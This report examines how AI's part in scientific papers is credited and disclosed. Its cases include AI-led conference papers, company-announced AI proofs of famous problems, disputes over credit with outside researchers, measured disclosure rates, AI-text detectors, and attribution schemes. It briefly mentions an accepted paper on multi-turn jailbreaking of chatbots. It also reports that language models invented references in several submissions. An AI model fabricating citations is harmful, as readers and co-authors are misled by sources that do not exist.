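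Acceptance was also an unreliable measure of quality, because the language models that did the first round of selection scored papers differently. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected its authors of reporting only their favourable results.

Bianchi and colleagues do not describe checking the reported shares against the agents' records, or specify what the percentages measure. A researcher who rejects nine of an agent's ten hypotheses has done most of the choosing but almost none of the typing, so the AI's share depends on which is counted. Researchers submitting papers also had a reason to put AI's share high, since the conference accepted only AI-led work. At an ordinary journal, they would be tempted to understate it.

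Comparisons between stages are more believable because the same person filled in all four. Authors reported more human work on hypotheses and experimental design than on analysis and writing. Someone who exaggerated the AI's share would probably have done so at every stage, which would not change this pattern.

The organisers also ran a program that searched the web for every work the submissions cited. It flagged nothing in 111 papers, about 44% of the complete submissions, but each of the others had at least one reference it could not match. Some of those references may exist, but several authors complained that their models had invented sources. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that the human co-authors check the work carefully. So even at a conference where every paper listed a model as first author, the human co-authors were responsible for catching its mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues'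 own paper about the conference has five human authors and an ordinary statement of what each did.

### AI-written papers under human review

Agents4Science set its own rules, but two companies had already submitted AI-written papers to venues with human reviewers. With the organisers' prior agreement, Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones.

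One of the three papers, about a training method that had failed to help, got scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance. Sakana's staff had picked the broad topic and chosen the three papers from a larger number the system produced. They withdrew the successful paper after review, as they had agreed to do, so nobody had to decide who would be listed as authors on a published version. When *Nature* published a paper about the system in 2026, the listed authors were the people who built it, because *Nature* does not accept AI systems as authors.

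The start-up Intology published a paper that its system Zochi had largely produced. ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, accepted the paper, which describes a way to get chatbots to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. Intology says people made the figures, fixed citation formatting and made minor corrections. The byline names two people, Andy Zhou and Ron Arel, but not Zochi.

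Working on figures and formatting would not qualify anyone for authorship under the ICMJE's criteria. Zhou and Arel have a better claim because they ran the system and will answer for the paper. But anyone who reads only the byline will assume they also did the research.

### Notes on who had the idea

Some of the most candid notes on AI's part in a paper come from theoretical computer science. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, the problem of finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the network and uses no randomness. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his wife spent roughly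 two years on the problem.

Aaronson quotes Khanna, Putterman and Song as writing that the main ideas in their paper were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then worked to "first carefully verify, and then to simplify and clarify the treatment". The byline does not mention the AI. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) cites the paper with Khanna, Putterman and Song as its only authors.

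The paper would fail the *European Journal of International Law*'s test, because the AI contributed more than the authors did. It does much better by Mirończuk's standard of authorial warrant. Simplifying a proof is hard without understanding it, so the simplification is decent evidence that the three authors could defend the result.

*Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) describes a similar division of labour on another problem about trees in networks. Its disclosure credits Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with discovering an initial algorithm and a result on how hard the problem is. The researchers simplified the algorithm, replaced one of its components and connected the hardness result to earlier work. They wrote the manuscript themselves, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to proofread it, and "take full responsibility" for the results.

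In *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams–Tutte Theorem* (2026), the researchers already had a weaker theorem and asked GPT-6 Astra whether they could improve it. After a long exploration, the model suggested that a stronger version was true and offered an approach. The researchers examined the approach and then developed a proof with "a substantially different structure". The published proof is therefore theirs, but the model proposed the result to prove, which can be a large part of the work in mathematics.

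The most detailed note is in the single-author paper *Minimum-Cost k-Arborescence Packing in Õ(km + k⁴n) Time* (2026). The author began the project in autumn 2025 without AI, but one argument had a gap. After GPT-6 Astra came out, the author gave it a write-up of the ideas so far, and it proposed the approach that became the paper's repair procedure. The author later suggested replacing one method with another, and the model worked out two of the devices this needed. The note also lists a reduction that the author devised alone and a lemma that the model helped to prove.

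That paper also thanks Thatchaphol Saranurak in its acknowledgements for suggesting the problem, recommending textbooks and pointing out that an existing algorithm could carry out one step. A separate "AI Methodology Statement" covers the model, which supplied ideas for several central steps. Readers can compare the two contributions because the author specified what each one was.

Other notes are much vaguer. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* states in an "AI Acknowledgement" that two OpenAI models "assisted with the development of some proofs". That could describe a model that had the central idea or one that filled in a routine step. Some papers put the model's help under an acknowledgement heading and others under methodology.

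### When a company runs the model

Credit is harder to follow when the people using a model work for the company that made it. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, posted on 20 November 2026, Aaronson (2026) described how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had got the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson credited the models in the title and Alpöge in the text for getting them to do it, and four days later he called the proof Anthropic's, all of which are reasonable descriptions.

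OpenAI named itself as the author of its proofs on the Erdős conjecture, in May 2026, and on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, in September. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for determining whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The European Mathematical Society observed in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that the paper lists OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

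OpenAI described its staff's part in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). They chose the problems and gave different versions of each question to separate groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful insights and share them between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to check it in Lean.

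In a university laboratory, a professor who decided which partial results to pass on, and to which students, would usually be the senior author. The ICMJE does not accept general supervision as grounds for authorship, but these decisions are closer to doing research than to running a department. The announcement does not name the people who made them. Readers know which company to question about the proof, but a mathematician on the company's team can't point to a byline when applying for a university post.

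In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her, told him that OpenAI's proof read as if its writer were on psychedelics, with many references to earlier work and little explanation of why it was relevant. Someone will have to do for these proofs what Khanna, Putterman and Song did for theirs. That is skilled work, but a hiring committee used to rewarding whoever proves a theorem first may not give it much credit.

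Anthropic gave its model more of the credit when it announced a discovery in biology that September. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude had made the find "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial immune system, first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in DNA, that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. The accompanying paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, credits the agents in its title, but its byline consists of six Anthropic employees.

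Yoon and colleagues made at least one important choice, picking reverse transcriptases, a family of enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, as the test case. Claude agents then searched a very large collection of protein sequences. According to the paper, the session records show that Claude noticed the unusual repeats by reading the DNA directly. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, according to Anthropic's announcement.

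Several biologists thought "discovery" was too strong a word. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, one biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often easier than working out what it does. The function of this system was still unknown. MIT Technology Review also objected that AI companies insist their systems make discoveries, when they could present them as tools, like microscopes.

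The objection about the word is fair, although biologists publish papers on patterns whose function they have not worked out. More generally, companies that sell AI models have a reason to overstate what the models did, while scientists submitting papers to journals have a reason to understate it. Neither account is reliable without records that outsiders can check.

### Buckmaster and OpenAI

Two disputes in September 2026 concerned people who had taken no part in the papers. One began with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had been working with Alpöge on the equations of fluid flow. They describe their work as a personal collaboration, not an Anthropic project. They used several companies' models, including OpenAI's.

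Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* gives Buckmaster's side. He and Alpöge had shown by 15 August that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. They were extending a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid had developed and few others were using. Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex throughout the project. On 6 September OpenAI staff told him their model had solved Navier–Stokes, also with a smooth force, which he called "a bright red flag". He asked whether the model had been trained on his Codex sessions and says he got no answer about training.

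Buckmaster also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice pushed to have Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge worked for a rival. Buckmaster says one proposal was for him to write up the Navier–Stokes result alone and acknowledge OpenAI's model. He had not seen the proof, and he turned the proposal down. He says that when he threatened to go public, he was asked the question that Live Science used as its title. He has asked for an independent investigation, but says he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and is not accusing anyone.

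OpenAI says that on 1 September its staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, and they decided to try their new model on all the open ones. Two of the four versions of the official Navier–Stokes problem allow an outside force. OpenAI says that it gave the forced and unforced versions to separate groups, so some of its agents would have been working on a forced problem regardless of the rumour. It says that after finishing, it contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge to offer a joint release, and it recognises that they were first to solve the forced Euler problem.

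The company denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, he denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work and apologised for one remark.

OpenAI has been less consistent about training. In its announcement, it wrote that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. In a later statement, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize*, it said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the previous two months to have influenced the system. That would cover the August breakthrough but not drafts from earlier in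 the year, when Buckmaster and Alpöge were already pursuing the same strategy.

OpenAI's explanation of the forced problem is plausible, and any agent could have read the published Madrid strategy, so "forced" is weaker evidence of copying. But the company accepts that a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work prompted its effort, and a rumour that a problem has been solved is useful to anyone who can put thousands of agents on it. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that people may now stop sharing promising ideas, since even a rumour can start a huge AI effort that overtakes the original project.

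Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's contribution is easier to credit, because they had published it. OpenAI's paper cites them, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported that Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, regards Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as the heroes of the story.

### The Copenhagen team and Anthropic

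The other dispute followed Anthropic's enzyme announcement. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the pattern but had not published it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had studied the enzymes for four years. The team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations, and decided to stop using Claude.

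Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. CNN reported in October that Mestre considered the two findings "essentially the same". He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

If Mestre is right about that, the announcement gave the model credit that belonged to Anthropic's scientists, and his own team's priority is a separate matter. The session records that Yoon and colleagues describe can show whether somebody pointed Claude towards the repeats during the search, but not why the scientists chose that family of enzymes beforehand or what the model had learned in training.

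### Why a better byline would not help

Authorship rules assign credit among those who worked on a paper. Buckmaster and Mestre were outside the projects, and they ask whether unpublished ideas they typed into a company's product reached the model or the staff who used it. Even if OpenAI had listed every employee and every model on its paper, Buckmaster would still not know whether his drafts had contributed to the proof.

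Science has older rules for using other people's ideas. Reviewers must keep manuscripts confidential, authors cite published work and thank colleagues for unpublished suggestions, and taking someone's idea without credit counts as plagiarism. These rules assume that people can know where they got an idea. Training on de-identified data breaks that assumption, because a company that has removed the names may have no easy way to trace an idea back to a user. Its employees could then sincerely but mistakenly deny copying it.

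Records kept before any dispute would help answer the question more than a longer author list would. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge the prompts it had used, which would show whether staff had given the pair's ideas to the agents. Ruling out that the model had learned the ideas in training would require a dated record of whose data went into it, which in practice only the company can supply. Until outsiders can inspect such records, a researcher with an unpublished idea has to take the company's word or, like Mestre, keep the idea out of its tools.

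## How often do authors disclose their use of AI?

Most large journals now ask authors to declare their use of AI, but only a small percentage of authors do so. Estimates based on the wording of papers suggest that AI use is many times more common than disclosure. The two figures are hard to compare because they usually come from different papers and count different things.

### What authors declare

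In January 2026, JAMA published two research letters on how often authors disclose their use of AI, one covering its own group of journals and the other covering the BMJ's. The figures below come from AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, and from Awesome Capital (2026), *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers*, a repost of a MedPage Today article about both letters.

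| | JAMA Network | BMJ Group |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | More than 105,000, to 13 journals | 25,114, to 49 journals |
| Period | 29 August 2023 to 31 October 2025 | 8 April to 6 November 2024 |
| Disclosed AI use | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Change over the period | From 1.71% to 5.97% | From 4.5% in April to 7.3% in October |
| Main purpose | Correcting or refining language (68% of disclosures) | Improving the writing (87%) |

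The BMJ's rate looks even higher next to JAMA Network's when both cover the same period. By 2 October 2024, authors had declared AI use in only 1.6% of JAMA Network submissions, according to a talk by JAMA's executive managing editor, Flanagin (2024), in *AI in Scholarly Publishing*.

The questions may explain part of the difference. The JAMA Network asks all authors about AI they used to create or edit the manuscript. Those who say yes must then describe "the AI-generated content" and name the model. An author who had a chatbot smooth a few paragraphs might not think of the result as AI-generated content. Authors also need not declare basic grammar and spelling checks, as Sakhnovsky explains in *Can JAMA Network Authors Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Content?*

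BMJ's *AI use* policy defines AI broadly enough to include grammar checkers, but only 12.7% of the BMJ disclosures named writing assistants, mainly Grammarly. Without those, the BMJ's disclosure rate would still be about 5%, so the JAMA Network's exemption for such tools explains little of the gap between the two publishers' rates.

Declarations are even rarer in published papers. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found them in 51 of 2,046 empirical articles (2.5%) from the first seven months of 2025. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed AI help with writing. The rate was rising, but had reached only 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025.

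He and Bu also checked the policies of 5,114 journals. About 70% had rules on AI, nearly all of them requiring disclosure. Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with such rules. That is roughly the share one would expect if the rules made no difference, although some of the rules were very new and the journals vary in size. AI-generated text also spread about equally fast in journals with and without a policy.

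### Estimating AI use from vocabulary

Language models use some words more often than scientists used to. "Delves" is the best-known example. The excess-vocabulary method uses this to estimate how many papers in a large collection AI has touched, without judging any single paper. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied an improved version to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. It works as follows:

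1. Choose marker words that could appear in a paper on any topic and that became much more common after ChatGPT. Holzwarth and colleagues used 379, including "these" and "potential".
2. For each month or year, calculate the share of papers that contain a marker word at least once.
3. Fit a straight line to the shares for 2018–2022 and extend it, to predict how common the word would have been without AI.
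4. Use the difference between the observed and predicted shares to work out the smallest share of papers that AI must have touched.

For example, 50% of abstracts in December 2025 contained "these", while the earlier trend predicted 33%. Out of every 100 abstracts, 33 would have contained the word anyway, and AI added it to 17 of the other 67. If AI had added "these" to every abstract it was used on, it must have been used on 17 out of 67, or about 25%. Since AI doesn't always use the word, the true share is probably higher. In general, if *q* is the observed share of abstracts containing a word and *p* is the predicted share, the share of papers with AI help is at least (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

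One word gives a weak lower limit, so the researchers repeated the calculation with groups of words, counting a paper if it contained any of them. With a larger group, nearly every AI-edited text contains at least one of the words, which brings the lower limit close to the true share. If the group is too large, nearly every human-written text contains one too, and the method can no longer detect a difference. Holzwarth and colleagues chose the group that gave the highest limit with an acceptable margin of error, and used that limit as their estimate. On simulated papers, where they knew the true share, the method was accurate to within two percentage points.

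They estimate that 89% of the biomedical papers published in December 2025 contained text written or edited by AI, as did 77% of those from 2025 as a whole. To compare sections fairly, they also took 255-word extracts from each. In December, 68% of extracts from discussion sections showed signs of AI, against 32% of those from methods sections. For whole papers in 2025, the estimates ranged from 28% for authors in the UK to 85% for those in South Korea. These figures don't measure how much of a paper AI wrote, so a paper with one AI-polished paragraph counts the same as one written entirely by AI.

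Older estimates are much lower, partly because researchers calculated them differently. Kobak and others published an earlier version of the method in 2025 that used only the difference between observed and predicted shares. It put AI use at 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, whereas the new version gives 31%.

The main weakness of this method is its assumption that human writing would have followed the old trend. Scientists who read a lot of AI-edited prose may start to write like it, while others avoid words they associate with chatbots. For this reason, *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) calls its figure a "conditional lower bound". The study checks the method on abstracts from 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT, so any excess the method finds there is an error. This check helps catch errors caused by ordinary changes of topic or formatting,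 but it can't detect imitation that began later.

Holzwarth and colleagues think such changes are smaller and slower than direct AI editing. Their estimate is consistent with a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70% of the researchers who responded said they used AI for help with writing.

There are fewer recent estimates for other fields. Holzwarth and colleagues cite Kyle Siler's estimate that AI was used in 57% of 2025 papers from Elsevier, MDPI, Frontiers and PLOS. They think this is too low, because Siler's method assumes that human and AI writing never use marker words at the same rate.

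### Detectors and their errors

AI detectors are text classifiers trained to tell AI-written text from human text. Unlike the vocabulary method, they classify each document individually. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a detector built for mathematical writing and applies it to arXiv papers that contain proofs. In 2026 it flagged between 12.5% and 42.5% of passages, depending on the field (mathematics, computer science or other) and on whether the passage was a proof or ordinary prose. The threshold was strict, meant to flag only one human-written passage in 10,000. The share of papers containing some AI text is probably higher, since these percentages count individual passages.

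Detectors of AI-written text can miss most of what a newer model writes. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on rewrites by each company's earlier models and set them to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. These detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites by 18 of the 20 later models, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Running a separate detector for each of the 23 models caught nearly every rewrite, but it also flagged about one in eight human-written abstracts.

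Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram, a detector that some journals and conferences use. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts and missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of the AI rewrites, depending on the field. On text like this, a flag from Pangram is strong evidence of AI use, but a clean result is only weak evidence that no AI was used.

Pangram might do worse on drafts by people writing in a second language. Published PNAS abstracts are a poor test of this because they have been through peer review and usually editing. In 2023 Weixin Liang and others reported that detectors were biased against non-native English writers, and He and Bu warn that their own estimates may contain false positives of this kind. The vocabulary method is less prone to this bias because it compares each country's papers with that country's earlier ones.

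### What the gap shows

The most direct comparison of disclosed and detected AI use comes from Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*. They ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles that JAMA Network Open published between January 2022 and March 2025. The detector flagged 195 as more than 10% AI-generated, and six of those (3.1%) disclosed AI help with the writing.

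Some of the 195 flagged articles were probably false alarms, since the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before AI tools became popular. If it wrongly flagged 1% throughout, about 70 of the flags were errors, and the disclosure rate among the rest would still be only about 5%. The detector flagged only six of the 15 articles in the sample that disclosed AI help, so it also missed some AI use, or the use was too light to count.

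The larger studies also suggest that many authors don't disclose their use of AI. By October 2025, JAMA Network authors were disclosing AI use in about 6% of submissions, while the vocabulary method found signs of it in 77% of that year's biomedical papers. The estimate for authors in mainly English-speaking countries is lower, at 37%, but that is still about six times the JAMA Network's disclosure rate. The exact ratio means little, because the disclosure rate covers submitted papers and the estimate covers published ones, many from journals with different rules. Still, differences between the samples are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

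The exemption for language help does not explain the gap either, at least at JAMA. Authors there need not declare basic grammar checks, but the sample acknowledgement that Sakhnovsky reproduces is for an author who used ChatGPT only to make the English more fluent. Anyone who did the same without declaring it broke the rule, perhaps unknowingly. Word counts and detectors cannot distinguish these authors from those who had a model write whole sections, so the gap is good evidence of under-reporting but weak evidence of misconduct.

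Vocabulary studies also miss the uses of AI that matter most for accountability. In the invented example, if the researcher rewrote the agent's draft from scratch, a vocabulary study would find no trace of the agent's hypothesis or its five analyses. In the JAMA Network data, 7.3% of disclosures mentioned using AI to develop statistical models and 6.3% mentioned other data analysis. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many authors used AI for these tasks without disclosing it.

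### Why authors stay silent

The BMJ researchers suggest that some authors leave out AI use deliberately and others don't know what they need to declare. The second explanation is plausible because it is hard to tell which uses must be declared. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (Matsubara, 2026) notes that many journals want authors to declare AI used to "revise, or edit" but not AI used to check grammar. Editors interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* said that even the disclosures they received often lacked basic details or appeared in the wrong place.

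Matsubara also thinks authors may fear that a polished manuscript will score lower if they declare AI help. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that JAMA's August 2026 guidance mentions a similar worry about biased editorial review. Caparelli Piochi's less sympathetic reason, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, is that authors who hide AI's part can claim all the credit. These explanations come from editors and commentators, and authors who don't disclose might give others.

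Authors have some reason to fear a penalty for disclosing AI use. In the experiments on delegated research and on clinicians' use of AI, people thought less of professionals who relied on it. But the delegated research experiment tested members of the public, and Mirończuk notes that its designers acknowledged editors and reviewers might react differently.

The JAMA Network letter reports that manuscripts that editors rejected, or authors withdrew, before review were more likely to disclose AI use than those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. This could reflect a penalty for disclosure, or it could mean that authors with weaker studies or less experience of writing in English were more likely to use AI and say so. To distinguish between these explanations, a journal would need to give reviewers the same manuscript with and without the disclosure.

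There is also some evidence that disclosing the most common use of AI would not bring a large penalty. In a Nature survey of 5,229 academics, summarised by Mirończuk, more than 90% considered AI editing and translation acceptable under at least some conditions. Most reviewers would therefore probably not object to a statement that a chatbot had corrected the English, though they might well object to one that it had written the discussion.

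### Enforcement

Journals mostly rely on authors to be honest about their use of AI. Roy Perlis, a JAMA editor who led the JAMA Network study, told MedPage Today that AI use was "absolutely underreported" and that journals had to trust authors, as they do with other declarations. BMJ reserves the right to screen submissions for AI-generated text and may reject a paper or amend it after publication if the declaration is inadequate.

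Naming AI as an author is much easier to spot. Flanagin's talk lists a nursing education article that named ChatGPT as a co-author until the journal corrected it. It also lists a paper on the US medical licensing exam that included ChatGPT in the byline of its preprint but not of the version published in *PLOS Digital Health*.

The clearest case of large-scale enforcement comes from computer science. In 2026 NeurIPS checked every submission to its position-paper track with Pangram and rejected 178 (18.4%) without review, which implies about 970 submissions. If Pangram is as accurate on position papers as it was on the PNAS abstracts, it probably flagged none of them wrongly. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would have wrongly flagged up to ten. That is a small share of submissions, but those authors would have to prove that they wrote their own papers. Nakajima and Mizuno recommend retesting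 detectors whenever a new model comes out, on text from older models as well as the new one.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a calendar month, citing a rise in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. The limit doesn't depend on AI detectors or on authors being honest about their use of AI, but it applies equally to people who write every word themselves.

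## How precisely can AI's part in a work be described?

Xexéo (2026) complains in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* that a statement such as "AI was used for manuscript preparation" does not distinguish correcting the language from framing the ideas. Since 2024 several researchers have designed more precise statements, mostly lists of tasks or grades of involvement. All of them depend on authors remembering what the AI did and being willing to report it.

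### Lists of tasks

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework* adapts CRediT, the list of 14 contributor roles, for AI tools. Weaver published it in November 2024 while working as a librarian at the University of Waterloo in Canada. An AID statement goes at the end of a paper and starts with the tool, its version and the dates of use. Authors add a short description under each heading that applies. The 13 headings are conceptualization, methodology, information collection, data collection method, execution, data curation, data analysis, privacy and security, interpretation, visualization, review and editing, translation, and project administration. Fixed punctuation separates the entries so that software can read them.

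CRediT has a role for writing the first draft, but AID has no such heading. Weaver edited the categories that overlap with CRediT because AI tools are not allowed to be authors, which may explain the omission. An author whose model wrote the first draft would have to report this under "review and editing", which would understate the model's contribution.

*GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy)*, by Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues (2025), covers drafting. It divides research into stages and each stage into tasks that an author might delegate to AI. Authors tick the tasks they delegated in an online form, the *GAIDeT Declaration Generator*, which sorts tasks into eight groups: developing the idea, reviewing the literature, methods, software, data, writing, ethics and supervision. The form produces a declaration to paste into the paper.

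According to Mirończuk, the taxonomy also indicates how much human oversight each task requires, but the ready-made declaration does not distinguish between levels of oversight. The sample declaration in *Taxonomy of Delegation*, an interview with one of GAIDeT's creators (Pinter and Suchikova 2025), describes every task as done "under full human oversight". CUNY AI Lab's *AI Use Disclosure*, a version of the form for researchers in New York, includes a similar assurance. Authors can edit the text, but those who don't will claim full oversight however much they checked. GAIDeT's creators concede in *GAIDeT*, a Leiden Madtrics blog post, that their taxonomy "cannot guarantee verification".

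### What a form changes

DAISY is an online form that covers six activities: ideation, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing. Authors rate AI support for each as none, low, medium or high. They can also name the tools, describe any data they shared with them and explain how people reviewed the output. The form turns the answers into a statement that authors can edit.

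Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) tested a disclosure form in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*. They asked 31 academics to choose a paper they had helped to write, draft an AI disclosure for it unaided, and then use the form. Publishers' policies mention six elements: the tool, its version, where in the paper it was used, for what purpose, to what extent, and who is responsible. The unaided statements contained an average of 1.90 of these elements, and those written with the form contained 4.42. The unaided statements reported where in the paper AI had helped in 16% of cases, compared with 81% for those written with the form.

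One participant, writing unaided, mentioned only "grammar edits" with ChatGPT. In their edited DAISY statement, the same person reported that AI had also drafted or rewritten some text and produced or revised several figures or tables. They named GPT-4o in the unaided statement and ChatGPT 5.2 in the DAISY one, so at least one of the statements was wrong or incomplete.

Part of the improvement in the averages comes from elements the form supplies itself, such as the sentence accepting responsibility. Everyone wrote the unaided version first, so practice may also have helped. Most importantly, Ahmetoglu and colleagues measured whether statements were complete, but could not check their accuracy because they had no record of what the AI had done.

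Any form that authors fill in when they submit a paper is only as accurate as their memory. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people came up with ideas and wrote alone, with AI, or with a mixture of the two. A week later, participants often misremembered whether an idea or sentence was their own, and those who had mixed the two made the most mistakes. Most papers take far longer than a week, so authors filling in a form at submission have to remember work from further back.

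A careful author can describe AI's part in a work precisely without a form. *Natural Products in Hashimoto’s Thyroiditis*, a review article, has an ordinary paragraph listing what ChatGPT did, from refining search terms to condensing text. It adds that people ran the searches, decided which studies were eligible and interpreted the evidence, and that the journal can request the prompt history.

### Grades of involvement

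Xexéo proposes six separate ratings, or facets. The first three in the table form a core version, and authors can add the others when more detail matters.

| Facet | Levels |
|---|---|
| Form: changes to an existing text | F0 none; F1 spelling; F2 grammar; F3 local style; F4 restructuring |
| Generation: how the text came about | G0 human-written; G1 AI completion; G2 simple prompt; G3 detailed prompt; G4 conversation; G5 multi-step process |
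| Evaluation: how anyone checked it | E0 no review; E1 automated only; E2 partial human review; E3 full human review; E4 multi-stage or independent checks |
| Intent: why the author used AI | I0 none or unspecified; I1 correcting language; I2 transforming text; I3 new text; I4 ideas, framing or argument |
| Control: who directed the work | C0 human; C1 AI within narrow limits; C2 guided interaction; C3 mostly AI, with human approval; C4 largely autonomous |
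| Traceability: what records exist | T0 none; T1 informal notes; T2 prompts or excerpts; T3 full logs, model versions and drafts; T4 independently verifiable |

These codes address the original complaint because they distinguish correcting spelling (I1) from forming the central idea (I4). They can describe a whole document or one paragraph. Using all six for each paragraph of a 100-paragraph paper would require 600 decisions, and Xexéo warns that so many choices could produce fatigue, inconsistency and false precision.

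Xexéo also says that researchers still need to test whether different people would choose the same codes. Xexéo wrote the article in a long conversation with an AI system, and rates its traceability T2 in one place and T3 in another. The article also gets E3, for full human review, because Xexéo checked its conceptual structure and main claims. That sounds closer to E2, which covers review of "selected aspects". Authors less familiar with the definitions will probably disagree more often.

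Caparelli Piochi presented a simpler taxonomy at ICML in 2026. It gives AI's part in a study a single level and matches that level with a form of credit.

| Level | What the AI does | Credit due |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Carries out computations that people specify | Citation or mention in the methods |
| 2. Assistant | Suggests options, and people decide | Acknowledgement with details of the model |
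| 3. Collaborator | Generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and people validate them | Structured statement of the AI's contribution |
| 4. Autonomous discoverer | Does independent research from start to finish | Compulsory AI contributor section, plus a statement of human accountability |

Caparelli Piochi considers the step from level 2 to level 3 the important one, though it is hard to tell where level 2 ends. The example for level 2 is brainstorming with a language model, but brainstorming can produce the hypothesis on which the whole paper rests.

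The taxonomy also assumes that autonomy, intellectual contribution and the opacity of the AI's reasoning increase together, but they don't have to. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is the example for level 1 because people direct it completely, but it is a large neural network whose reasoning is hard to follow.

When nobody can explain how a system reached a result, Caparelli Piochi would hold authors responsible for the checks they designed and carried out. This is a weaker requirement than Mirończuk's authorial warrant, under which authors must understand and defend the claim itself. It also makes a description of the checks essential, and Caparelli Piochi would require one at levels 3 and 4.

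### The invented example in two schemes

The researcher in the invented example could describe the paper with AID or Xexéo's codes. The table assumes the researcher edited the entire draft and published the agent's full records.

| What happened | AID heading | Xexéo's code for the whole paper |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposed the hypothesis | Conceptualization | I4 |
| The agent wrote the code and ran five analyses | Data analysis | None |
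| The agent drafted the paper | None for first drafts | G5 |
| The researcher set the question and approved the result | None | C3 |
| The researcher reran two analyses | None | None |
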